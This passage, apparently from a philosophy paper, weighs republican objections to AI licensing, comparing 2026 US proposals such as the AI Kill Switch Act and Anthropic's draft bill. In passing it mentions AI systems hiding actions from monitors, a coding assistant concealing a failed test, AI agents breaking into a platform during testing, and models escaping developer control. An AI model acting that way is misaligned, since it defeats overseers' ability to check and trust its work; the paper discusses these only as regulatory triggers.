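Pettit accepts that subordination is a real complaint but denies that it is what republicans had in mind all along. When people complain of having a master, he thinks, they object mainly to the master's power over them, and they rank below him because everyone knows he has that power. He also quotes Jake Zuehl, who calls the wrongness of slavery and caste "heavily overdetermined", meaning that each is wrong for several independent reasons. Pettit uses this to show that the standard examples don't support Kolodny's view over his own, but they don't support Pettit's over Kolodny's either, since our horror at slavery might have more to do with inferiority, or with the likelihood of abuse, than with unchecked power as such.

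Pettit's main criticism of Kolodny is that goodwill could put things right if the wrong were subordination. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that Torvald could remedy her subordination by being entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretting his power, but that her domination would remain until the law changed. Kolodny's view also seems to allow Nora to end her own subordination by defying Torvald, so that she could blame herself for being submissive. Pettit dislikes this moralism. He thinks that people under another's power can complain to a state that has failed to protect them, even when nobody in the relationship is at fault.

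Pettit slightly overstates the contrast. By his own account of Kolodny's view, the weaker person's submission is enough for subordination. If Nora is grateful to Torvald for not using his power, she remains subordinate to him however much he regrets having it. So his goodwill removes the wrong only if she also stops fearing his power and thanking him for not using it. But these are all changes in how the couple think and behave, and none requires a change in the law, so the contrast is correct in that respect.

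Kolodny's view would make the objection to AI licensing weaker than Pettit's does. Kolodny thinks nobody can rank beneath a collective body such as an agency, so the complaint would have to be against its officials, who he says are just "other people" without their robes and badges. If an official deals with a developer twice a year, about one product and under rules that apply to everyone, those limits thoroughly temper the official's power. The director of a single government-run AI project might have less tempered power. If the director decided for years which researchers could work on advanced AI, and they had nowhere else to do it, their position would be closer to the hierarchies Kolodny objects to.

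A director can treat his staff as inferiors even while his laboratory cures diseases, so the project's success would not answer the researchers' complaint. Evidence about how he treats them and how they respond could answer it. Suppose he never used or enjoyed his power over them, and they neither feared it nor felt grateful for his restraint. Kolodny would then have little reason to say that he had made them his inferiors, but Pettit would still say that he dominated them if he could end their careers at will.

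## Which evidence the objection can ignore and which it cannot

To say that the laboratory's director dominates his researchers, Pettit would have to know whether the director can end their careers and whether anybody can stop him, but not how he has treated them. These are questions of fact, and the answers might show that the director dominates nobody.

Four kinds of evidence therefore matter to a republican who objects to centralized control of AI: whether the power exists, whether the people subject to it control it, how much domination the alternatives contain, and how much harm would follow from doing without centralized control. The first two can defeat the complaint itself, while the last two can only show that something else matters more.

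### Good officials and good results

Premise 3 already allows for wise officials and good results. If researchers showed that a licensing board had made better decisions over five years than the best independent experts would have, a republican could accept the finding in full and still hold the objection.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, when others leave us alone because they choose to, that is "no evidence that we avoid domination". The entry reports that Pettit held in 2012 that only outside checks reduce domination, and that an inner restraint counts only if it disables someone as a deep neurosis would. On this view, a conscientious official who could refuse applicants at will would dominate them, but one with a phobia of signing refusals would not. This sounds odd, but it follows from the theory because the conscientious official could still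 change her mind.

Some philosophers think that character and conduct matter more than the objection allows. Melvin Rogers has studied nineteenth-century Black American writers, such as David Walker and Maria W. Stewart, who objected to white Americans' contempt as well as their power. Rogers concludes that legal checks were necessary but could not repair that contempt. On his view, the powerful must correct their contempt as well as accept legal checks, and good behaviour does not excuse unchecked power.

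Ian Shapiro's objection is more awkward for Pettit. He imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but, as everyone knows, only ever beats up the Black ones. It seems natural to say that he dominates only the Black children. If a licensing board could refuse anyone but had only ever refused the government's critics, Shapiro might say that it dominates only the critics. On that view, the board's record would matter a great deal. Pettit can reply that the other applicants are safe only until the board's dislikes change, and that the critics are worse off because they are more likely to be refused, though the board has the same power over everyone. This reply seems to be enough, provided republicans admit that domination isn't the only thing wrong with such a board.

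### What the power is for, how officials use it, and whose it is

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions that anyone with power over others has to answer. The "what" question is whether they use that power for justified ends. The "how" question is whether they follow proper procedures, such as keeping within set limits, applying published rules consistently and letting people contest decisions. The "who" question is whether they are the right people to have the power. For governments, Lazar thinks this depends on democratic authorisation.

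Evidence that a regulator is wise or effective bears only on the "what" question. Lazar rejects the view that competence gives anyone a right to rule. He thinks that using power well and by fair procedures may give someone a strong claim to authority, but the political community still has to grant that authority.

In Lazar's example from *Automatic Authorities*, health authorities wanted phone apps to help trace the contacts of people infected with COVID-19. To work properly on most phones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had designed, and the companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Even if the companies weighed privacy against public health correctly, Lazar thinks the decision belonged to the health authorities of liberal democracies. Similarly, he argues that showing an AI system is safe, or aligned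 with human values, doesn't show that it may govern anyone.

Lazar adds that people must be able to find out whether those in power meet these standards. Suppose a town secretly picks a hundred residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record. A stranger who orders you to pick up some litter can't prove that the town chose him, even if it did, and Lazar doubts that his order gives you any reason to obey. An AI oversight scheme could fail in the same way if officials and laboratories agreed in private on the terms of a release. Even if the officials had followed excellent procedures, nobody outside could tell, and that lack of evidence would itself be an objection to the scheme.

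Lazar understands freedom as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, rather than as non-domination, partly because he thinks nobody could remove every possibility of domination. A record without wrongful interference would therefore partly answer his worry about freedom. It would do much less to answer his other two worries, that power over others makes people unequal and that a society where a few hold power without authorisation does not govern itself. So an objection to centralized control can still hold when the results are good, even if Carter and Kramer are right about what freedom is.

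### Whether the power exists

According to Premise 1, centralized control gives some body the power to interfere, but a statute alone doesn't prove that a body has that power. If a law requires a licence to train large models, but the licensing office has no inspectors and developers can easily train equally good models abroad, the office can remove very few of their options. Washington's "voluntary" system suggests that officials can have much more power than that without a licensing statute.

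*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that nobody can build frontier AI without frontier computing power, and treats American export controls on advanced chips as compute governance in practice. Those controls exist to deny capabilities to adversaries, mainly China, and the paper argues that the approach has even clearer limits as a way of governing developers at home. A republican may still object that compute control gives officials a great deal of power, since an official who can cut off a company's chips can also threaten to do so. This objection holds even if compute control is poor policy because it is bad for regulating companies in detail.

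Evidence that a scheme doesn't work supports the objection that it is useless but weakens the republican objection. If a study showed that developers easily evade licensing, for example, it would also show that officials don't have much power over them. An opponent can still say that licensing would be both useless and oppressive if it would bind law-abiding companies and miss the smugglers, but then only the companies' staff and customers would have the republican complaint.

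Surveys of how much people depend on AI models, and how easily they could switch to other tools, also matter because they help show whether a board's power reaches anyone's basic liberties.

### Ten years without abuse

A regulator's record might seem most useful for assessing premise 2, that the power is arbitrary. Suppose a licensing board has run for ten years and nobody has found any abuse. The board may be controlled, meaning courts, legislators and voters can effectively check it, or merely benevolent, meaning its members can do as they like and happen to behave well. Suppose we think these equally likely before looking at the record.

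A controlled board will probably have a clean record after ten years, so let the probability be 0.95. A benevolent board will probably have one too, so let the probability be 0.90. (These figures correspond to a risk of abuse of about 0.5 percent a year for the controlled board and 1 percent a year for the benevolent one.) Because we began with even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

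probability that the board is controlled = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Ten years of good behaviour have raised our estimate from 50 percent to about 51 percent. The encyclopedia's "no evidence" is therefore only a slight exaggeration. If each decade were independent of the last and the figures stayed the same, reaching 90 percent would take about four hundred years of good behaviour.

The result depends heavily on the 0.90. Someone who thinks unchecked officials usually go wrong might give an uncontrolled board only an even chance of staying clean for a decade. The same record should then raise their confidence that the board is controlled to about 66 percent. The more firmly people believe that unchecked power corrupts, the more a clean record should persuade them that somebody is checking it. Pettit's kindly master is a hard case because we would expect him to behave well with or without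 a check.

The record is far better evidence for forecasting abuse. Suppose someone opposes the board because they fear abuse, and thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent a year. At 20 percent, the probability of a clean decade would be only about 0.11. After such a decade, they should be about 89 percent confident that the risk is 1 percent, which should remove much of their worry, though the same ten years give a republican almost no evidence about control.

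A republican should look instead for events that would be unlikely unless someone could overrule the board. Suppose that during the decade courts ruled against it several times, perhaps for misreading its statute, and it issued licences it had clearly wanted to refuse. Let the probability of this be 0.60 if the board is controlled, since some applicants will sue and win, and 0.05 if the board is merely benevolent, since a board that nobody can overrule will rarely obey a court. Starting again from even odds, this evidence raises the probability that the board is controlled to 0.60 / 0.65, or about 92 percent.

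These numbers are illustrative, and a sceptic could challenge the 0.05 because decent officials might obey a court out of respect, even without a penalty for refusing. If a benevolent board would do so 30 percent of the time, the rulings would raise the probability of control only to about 67 percent. So the best evidence comes from cases where the board strongly disagreed with the ruling and would have faced a penalty for ignoring it. Other useful evidence would be that the legislature had once rewritten the board's criteria over its protests, or dismissed a director who had powerful friends.

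On the same figures, a board that has never lost a case looks worse than one that has lost several. The probability of no rulings against it is 0.40 for a controlled board and 0.95 for a benevolent one, so a clean record lowers the probability of control to about 30 percent. This evidence should not be given too much weight, because a board that expects courts to overrule it may take care to avoid losing. But a regulator's record of never losing in court does not reassure a republican.

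A single proven abuse has a probability of 0.05 under the controlled board and 0.10 under the benevolent one, so it would lower the probability of control from 50 to about 33 percent. That is a bigger change than ten clean years produce, but what happened next would matter more. If the official lost her job and the applicant got his licence, the episode as a whole would be evidence that the checks work.

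It would often be quicker to find out directly who can overrule the board than to infer it from the board's record. Someone who knew this for certain would learn nothing more about control from the record. Reading the statute is a good start, but it can mislead, because a right of appeal does little if the court takes six years or always defers to the board. A long list of cases the board has lost shows that it is bound by rules, which is roughly what Lovett requires, but Pettit would also want to know whether the public can change those rules.

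### A standing complaint and a final verdict

Philosophers call a consideration *pro tanto* when it counts for or against something but other considerations can outweigh it. A broken promise is a pro tanto wrong. If I promise to meet a friend for lunch and miss it because I stopped to help at a car crash, I did the right thing, but she still has a complaint and I owe her an apology.

Pettit himself says that the domination of a choice may always be pro tanto bad. He calls domination "indubitably objectionable" when it extends to people's basic liberties. People dominated in this way therefore have a serious complaint, but it may still be possible to justify the arrangement.

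Only the standing complaint holds however good the results are. Whether a government should have a licensing board, all things considered, depends on how much good the board would do and what would happen without it. Refusing to set one up would leave in place the corporate power that Hamilton criticises on republican grounds, and might also let a catastrophe happen. These are matters of evidence, though people may disagree about how to weigh them and how large a harm would have to be to override the complaint.

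| Kind of finding | Does it move a republican? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The board's members are wise and kind | No | The complaint already allows for this |
| The board has prevented serious attacks | Only on the final verdict | Good results can outweigh the complaint but don't answer it |
| The board has ten years without abuse | Barely | A merely benevolent board would probably have the same record |
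| Developers can easily ignore the board | Yes, on the complaint | Officials can't dominate people whose choices they can't affect |
| Courts have overruled the board and it obeyed against its wishes | Yes, on the complaint | This would be unlikely if nobody could check it |
| The board's power doesn't reach any basic liberty | Yes, on the complaint | Domination of minor choices is a much less serious matter |
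| People would face more domination without the board | Only on the final verdict | The board's power is still arbitrary, but abolishing it might be worse |
| Many people would die without the board | Only on the final verdict | The harm may justify the power without making it accountable |

Opponents of AI licensing can easily move from claiming that no amount of good evidence could make unchecked power acceptable to claiming that licensing is wrong whatever the evidence. The second claim follows only if nothing could ever outweigh the objection to unchecked power, which is a much stronger premise. The example of the kindly master doesn't support that premise, because freeing the slave would cause no disaster.

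Supporters of licensing can make the opposite mistake and treat a favourable verdict as settling the complaint. Lazar thinks that a good enough end can *override* objections to power, but that this leaves a "moral residue". The end can override them only when nobody could achieve a comparable end by less objectionable means. So a government that defends an uncontrolled board by pointing to the attacks it has prevented must also show that a board subject to appeals would have prevented far fewer. Lazar says that to *silence* the objections, the government would have to use the power properly and have the authority to use it. He thinks there is always reason to try to silence them, even when a good enough end overrides them.

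Lazar also thinks that the person subject to a decision may not be the one with the best complaint. Suppose an official with no legal authority orders a company to stop training a model that really would have helped terrorists build a weapon. Lazar's view suggests that the company's founder may have no valid complaint, since nobody should have been training that model, although she might still object that she never got a hearing. But everyone else can complain that the official had no authority to make the decision. They could be glad that he stopped the training and still demand a law specifying who may give such orders.

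## Whether an accountable AI licensing system is arbitrary power

By the end of 2026 Washington had several proposals for such a law. Two members of the House had introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, three senators were negotiating another, and one of the leading AI companies had drafted its own. A fourth proposal would make every AI company apply for a charter. Supporters of each could say that it would give the state's power over AI a proper legal basis. Whether that power would still be arbitrary, as premise 2 of the republican objection claims, depends on the details.

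### Three ways a state can dominate

Every state interferes with its citizens when it makes laws, enforces them and decides who has broken them. In his 2026 paper, Pettit names three powers that would turn this interference into domination and suggests a remedy for each.

A state has *corralling* power if it can force people to live under it or stop them from leaving. Everybody now has to live under some state, but Pettit attributes this to history and doesn't count it as any particular state's power. A state can still stop its own citizens from leaving, and the remedy is a constitutional right to leave, which the citizens themselves uphold.

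A state has *discriminatory* power if it can deal with each person as it likes, without treating like cases alike. The remedy is the rule of law. Laws should be general, apply to everyone and stay fairly stable. Different agencies should interpret them the same way, and people should be able to find out what the laws are, understand them and plan by them. Pettit suspects that these requirements will have little effect unless the constitution divides power among bodies that check one another, including independent courts.

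A state that let people leave and treated them all alike could still have *discretionary* power, which is the power to impose whatever uniform laws it wants. For example, it could ban AI tutors for every child even if hardly anyone wanted the ban. The remedy is popular control, in which citizens elect legislators and oversee other appointments, directly or through their representatives, and any person or group can challenge the government in the courts, in the media or on the streets.

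These remedies have to bind officials whether or not they agree. Kolodny proposes similar conditions, such as that officials act only for impersonal reasons and answer to citizens, but Pettit complains that readers could take them as moral advice. A licensing director who treats all applicants alike because she believes in fairness still has the power to discriminate, even though she has decided not to use it.

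### The tough-luck test

Popular control can't give everyone the decisions they want. Pettit imagines someone who learns that the government is going to build a prison in their backyard. He thinks the system of control is good enough if even this person has good reason to think that losing was just tough luck and didn't depend on the authorities' ill will or indifference toward them.

The test is about the reasons people have, not their feelings, so a founder may be certain that the regulator hates her and be wrong. Even if an inspector does dislike her and is delighted to find that her model explains how to make nerve gas, the decision to halt the model is still tough luck if any inspector who followed the rules would have made it. She can also keep trying to get the decision reversed.

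The test doesn't measure competence, so a panel of honest but confused officials could pass it even if they halted a harmless model. The founder's grievance would be that the system works badly, and better results would resolve it.

Applying the test, though, requires working out what the system would have decided without the hostility, and nobody can do that if there are no known criteria and no record of similar cases. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that nearly a week later the government had still given no official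 explanation, and that a bipartisan group of House members was asking whether rival companies should expect the same. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and had issued the order "reluctantly" after the company refused, according to the Miami Herald.

Sacks may be right, and the order may have been wise. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The EFF, a digital rights group, says the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it resisted demands to use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans. So people at Anthropic, and customers who lost access, had good reason to wonder whether a company on better terms with the administration would have received the same letter. Even if a fair process would have produced the same order, nobody outside the government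 could tell, so the order fails the tough-luck test.

Anthropic had already challenged the "supply chain risk" label in court. Tech Policy Press lists the company's grounds, which included free speech, due process and abuse of discretion, and the law firm Faegre Drinker notes that Anthropic won a preliminary victory on March 26. A court that can rule against the Pentagon is the sort of check Pettit has in mind. It didn't prevent the June order, though, because a different department used a different power. A licensing law could have the same weakness if it carefully limited one power and left officials free to use the others.

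### The proposals of 2026

None of the proposed laws had passed by the beginning of December 2026. Only one of the five arrangements here had a bill number, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In late November it was still with the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

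Anthropic's bill was an early private draft that the company had shown to lawmakers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act was an outline without legislative text (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had published no text by mid-September, when *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described their talks. Thune, a Republican, will no longer be majority leader in January because Democrats won both chambers in November.

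The White House accord is in effect, but only as a promise. The heads of six technology companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

| Proposal | Who decides | On what criteria | Who can contest, and where | When the power lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A "covered incident" has occurred, and the action is proportionate to it | The company: first to the Secretary, then in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | No date, either for the power or for an order |
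| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in D.C., if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Presumably the company, before the same judge | No date reported |
| National AI Charter Act (outline) | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority for the rest | Conditions on ownership, boards and safety, plus federal tests for high-risk systems | No route of appeal reported | Companies need reapproval every ten years, but the government's power continues |
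| Senate draft | The federal government, to an extent the senators haven't settled | The model is among the most capable and is unsafe | The company, in federal court | No date reported |
| White House accord | The companies, with outside auditors | The companies' own internal controls | Nobody, since no court can enforce it | Whenever a company stops honouring it |

None of these would give the state corralling power. A researcher who disliked the new rules could take a job in Toronto. A single AI project might create that power if the government stopped its scientists from emigrating because they knew state secrets, or if every country able to build advanced AI joined it. Pettit's reply that nobody is to blame for a world full of states wouldn't excuse governments that had agreed to close off the alternatives.

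### Who has to be convinced

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Lieu as saying that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His bill contains limits that a republican would welcome. It covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The Secretary can give an emergency order only after a covered incident, and must report to Congress on each one.

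Much then depends on what counts as an incident. Some kinds are easy to verify, such as unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. But the definition also covers any system that hides an action from a monitoring mechanism or pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that concealed a failed test from the software checking its work might qualify. If so, every large developer could have incidents in an ordinary month, and the Secretary could choose which company to act against. That would be discriminatory power, even though the law's wording applies to everyone. The proportionality requirement helps limit this power, since a court would probably not accept a shutdown as proportionate to one hidden test failure.

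The definition may also be too narrow. It leaves out incidents during structured testing, but the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover such an incident. Officials would have to decide, and they could reasonably disagree.

Congress would write the first definition of which companies and systems the law covers, but the Secretary, a member of the cabinet, would revise it every year. The bill lists factors to consider, such as the burden on small businesses and a system's capabilities, along with "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant".

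A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also petition the appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, or $600 million over thirty days, which is more than the yearly revenue that brings a company under the law. In practice the company would have to obey the order while contesting it.

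Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government is "far more likely" to misuse the power than to stop a real emergency with it. That is a forecast, whereas the republican objection is about what the text permits, and it is made on behalf of users, whom Thierer doesn't mention there. After an incident, the Secretary could order the company to cut off any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as a risk, even if the risk is only a breach of the company's terms of service. The company must tell affected users about the order as far as it practicably can, but only the company can appeal. If the order cut off someone who relied on the model for her work and had criticised the department, she could only ask the company to appeal, and it would have little reason to do so for one customer.

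Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model but could not halt it on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft grew out of the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which lists possible safeguards against overreach. An agency could be limited to pursuing specific violations, with no power to act on its own assessment of risk. It could be required to hold equally capable models to the same standards. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary remedy, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

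These provisions guard against discriminatory power better than anything in the Kill Switch Act. A developer who loses before an independent judge, under a standard that also applies to its rivals, has much better reason to regard the loss as tough luck than one who gets a letter from a cabinet member. But the judge would have to estimate a future risk, which leaves more room for opinion than determining whether ten people have died.

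The draft would also forbid every other department, agency and officer to suspend a model, but the June order came from Commerce, the one department that keeps a role. That order restricted foreign access and left the shutdown to Anthropic. It is unclear from press accounts of the draft whether Commerce could still issue an order like that without going to a judge.

Under Jayapal's outline, Congress would approve each AI company worth $1 billion or more, much as governments charter national banks, and each would need reapproval every ten years. This is a strong check on discretionary power, because voters can dismiss the people who decide, but it is a very poor safeguard against discriminatory power. A vote on one named company is not a general law, and members of Congress could vote against the company because of its politics, its donations or the state where it employs people. If Congress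 failed to vote, the company would presumably lose its right to operate without anyone giving a reason. Federal safety inspectors could also trigger a company's emergency shutdown by direct order. The outline doesn't yet define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter.

Anthropic's draft and Jayapal's outline show that the remedy for discriminatory power can conflict with the remedy for discretionary power. A court applying fixed criteria is good at treating like cases alike but responds little to what voters want, while a legislature deciding case by case is more responsive to voters but less consistent. Pettit wants both remedies, and the natural way to combine them is for Congress to write the criteria but stay out of individual decisions.

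The Senate draft is too unsettled to judge. The senators reportedly intend to let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, which is promising, but they haven't agreed on how much power the government should have.

The accord gives the government no new legal power, so in that sense it dominates nobody, but it also doesn't limit the powers that officials used in June. A company that signed because it hoped for good relations with the White House still depends on those relations. The public couldn't use the accord to make the companies take more care, because the accord consists of promises that they can drop.

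### Equal strictness, unequal domination

A stricter law is not necessarily a more dominating one. Imagine two laws that each lead to five shutdowns in ten years, of the same five models and for the same number of days. Under one, a minister may halt any model she considers dangerous. Under the other, a model must stop if the agency proves to a judge that it has escaped its developer's control or killed ten people, and it can restart when an independent laboratory confirms the repair. The two laws would cost the same and prevent the same accidents.

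Under the judge's law, a developer can work out in advance how the law applies to it. It can criticise the minister, and if she spares a friendly company after an escape, that company's competitors can point to the rule she has ignored. Under the minister's law, every developer has to stay in her favour, including the many she will never halt. Carter and Kramer would say developers are less free under the minister's law only if she would treat her critics worse, while Pettit would say they are less free even if she would not.

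Strictness and domination can also vary independently in real bills. The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold for harm than Anthropic's draft, at ten deaths rather than more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, and $100 million in damage rather than more than $1 billion. If Congress put the lower figures into Anthropic's draft and kept the judge, the law would become stricter but no more arbitrary. If it kept the higher figures and let the Commerce Secretary decide alone, the law would become more arbitrary without becoming stricter on paper. That would resemble the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, under which the Secretary could issue an emergency order on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was revising it in November.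 Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls Anthropic's draft "weaker" than this bill. Anthropic's draft does make it harder for the government to act, but some of the hurdles protect people from arbitrary power, and someone worried about catastrophe might want to lower the thresholds and keep that protection.

A complete ban may leave officials less to decide than a permissive law with exceptions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed barring the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new agency exists. Their proposal is stricter than anything in the table, but during the pause no official could favour one developer over another by granting it a licence. Someone would still have to decide which projects count as advanced.

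### Discretion, secrecy, capture and ignorance

Even a well-written statute leaves many decisions to the officials who apply it. In *Taming the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on republicanism and bureaucracy, Yang (2024) argues that republicans rely too heavily on legislation to control officials. Yang contends that legislation fails to guide how officials use their power, that agencies insulated from politics conflict with non-domination, and that relying on legislation marginalizes ordinary citizens.

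The point about insulation is a problem for anyone designing an AI regulator, since insulation is the usual protection against interference by politicians and lobbyists. A republican might try to insulate officials from private pressure while keeping them open to public challenge. For example, the agency could hold hearings that anyone may attend and answer objections in writing, but its staff would be barred from taking phone calls about a pending case from the president's office or a company's lawyers. Even then, the public would mostly hear about decisions that someone had publicised.

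Secrecy makes all of this harder, but some secrecy about AI is reasonable. Officials can't publish a full account of how a model would help someone make a pathogen. Intelligence agencies may know that a hostile state has stolen a model but be unable to say how. Keeping the evidence secret seems tolerable if the legal standard is public and a judge has seen the evidence. A secret standard is much harder to defend, because the public can't tell whether a decision met it.

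The Kill Switch Act would exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also stop outsiders from finding out whether the Secretary had shut down one company and done nothing about a similar incident at another. Publishing a summary of each incident, with the technical details removed, would let people check for favouritism without helping anyone build a weapon. Anthropic suggests something similar for companies' own risk reports. Developers would state what kind of information they had removed, and an outside evaluator who had seen the full report would say publicly whether the removals were appropriate.

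Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. In republican terms, a captured agency lets those companies use the state's power to dominate their smaller rivals and the public. Because Pettit counts indifference as hostility, such an agency would fail the tough-luck test even if it acted without malice. If a small laboratory lost its licence under criteria that its largest competitor had helped to draft, its head would have good reason to doubt that this was just bad luck.

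There is already some reason to worry about this. In addition to Anthropic's draft, OpenAI published a federal blueprint in June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines. Newsquawk, a financial news feed, relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Some of this may show only that companies understand the subject and that legislators listen to them.

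Anthropic's draft is strongest where the company's interests coincide with republican principles. Its limits on the Commerce Department protect everyone who depends on a model, but they protect the model's developer most. The draft does less to constrain companies, which could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The framework published in June had gone further. It suggested a common industry fund to pay evaluators, waiting periods before they took jobs in the industry, and random assignment to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Press accounts of the draft don't mention these ideas or any way for members of the public to complain that an evaluator had been too lenient.

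The Commerce Department already licenses exports of advanced chips. Its record there bears on three of the proposals, because Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would give the department a central role and the senators' talks involve the committee that oversees it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of the department's dealings with Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. House Democrats have begun an investigation. If the department had had to publish its contacts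 with companies and its reasons for transferring cases, outsiders could judge whether Nvidia had received special treatment.

A regulator can also lose control because it doesn't understand what it is regulating. Anthropic concedes that there isn't yet a mature system of independent evaluators. If a licensing board can't test a model itself, it has to rely on either the developer or an evaluator who may have trained at the developer's rival, and whoever it relies on effectively makes the decision. Courts have a similar problem, because a judge who can't follow the technical evidence is likely to defer to the agency.

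According to Stan, the senators' main disagreement is about who should run the safety tests. This matters because the power to block models is only as controlled as the tests that trigger it. Anthropic proposes building up a government agency that could do the evaluations itself and perhaps eventually replace the private evaluators. Unless the agency paid salaries that compete with the laboratories', its best staff would keep leaving for them.

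### A design that could pass

A licensing law could pass the tough-luck test if it combined the better parts of these proposals with provisions they lack. Congress would write criteria that developers could apply to their own models before submitting them. The agency could propose changes, but they would take effect only after public notice and would never apply to a case already in progress. The same thresholds would apply to all equally capable models, whoever owned them.

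Officials could halt a model on their own authority for perhaps fourteen days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge had upheld it. A lawyer with a security clearance would see any secret evidence and argue for the company, and the judge would give as many of the reasons in writing as safety allowed. The exact number of days matters less than the rule that the order ends if officials and judges do nothing.

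Official inaction also has to count differently in licensing than in emergency shutdowns. When a company needs permission before it can release a model, an official can block the release by ignoring the application. One remedy would be to grant the licence automatically after a deadline, but a dangerous model might then be approved because the agency was short of staff. It would be safer to let the applicant go to court as soon as the deadline passed, where the agency would have to explain the delay.

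The law would let users as well as companies contest a decision, since users have the stronger complaint. A hospital that lost a diagnostic model could ask for time to switch to another. People living near a laboratory could ask a court to make the agency act after an incident, which would help if the agency had become too friendly with the industry. The agency would assign evaluators to companies by lot and pay the evaluators from a common fund. The law's procedure would be the only way for Commerce or any other department to halt a model on safety grounds. The law would expire after some years unless Congress renewed it.

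Suppose the founder of a small company loses under this law because a randomly chosen evaluator found that her model could design a dangerous virus, and a judge agreed. She thinks the evaluator was wrong, and she may be right. But she can see that two larger companies had to withdraw models with the same test score, her lawyer has read the evidence, and the official who dislikes her had no vote. She has good reason to think that anyone in her position would have lost. Pettit could say that the licensing system interfered with her without dominating her, so premise 2 would be false of it.

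An accountable licensing system would still leave officials some arbitrary power. An agency with forty inspectors and three hundred models to examine has to decide which to examine first, and an official with a grudge could send inspectors to the same company every year. Choosing models at random would prevent this, but inspectors would examine some harmless models before riskier ones. Inspecting models in a published order of capability, with a few places drawn at random, might be a reasonable compromise, but someone would still have to decide how to rank untested models.

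## Whether popular control answers the objection, and for whom

The courts, elections and hearings that would keep a licensing agency in check all depend on the public. Voters have to vote out a legislature that writes bad criteria, and people would have to protest if a government began to ignore its judges. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a public strong enough to control the state must also be strong enough to dominate any of its own members, a problem he thinks no statute can solve. If he is right, everyone is dominated whether or not a country licenses AI, and republicans have no special complaint against licensing.

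### Three kind masters

Simpson argues that two of Pettit's commitments are inconsistent. The first is that only an outside check on the powerful makes people free of them, because a master's own decency doesn't count. The second is that the people control the state through their readiness to resist it, by voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution.

Simpson's main example is a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere on his own, but any two of them are. Suppose one master wants to interfere and the other two, being kind, refuse to help. The slave does as he likes only because those two keep refusing, so each of them dominates him. Now suppose all three are kind. Simpson thinks they still dominate the slave, for reasons Pettit himself gives. The slave would still be wise to ingratiate himself with his masters, which Pettit treats as a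 sign of unfreedom, and only the masters' own characters stop them from interfering. If a single master still dominates his slave when he is kind, it is hard to see why three kind masters would not.

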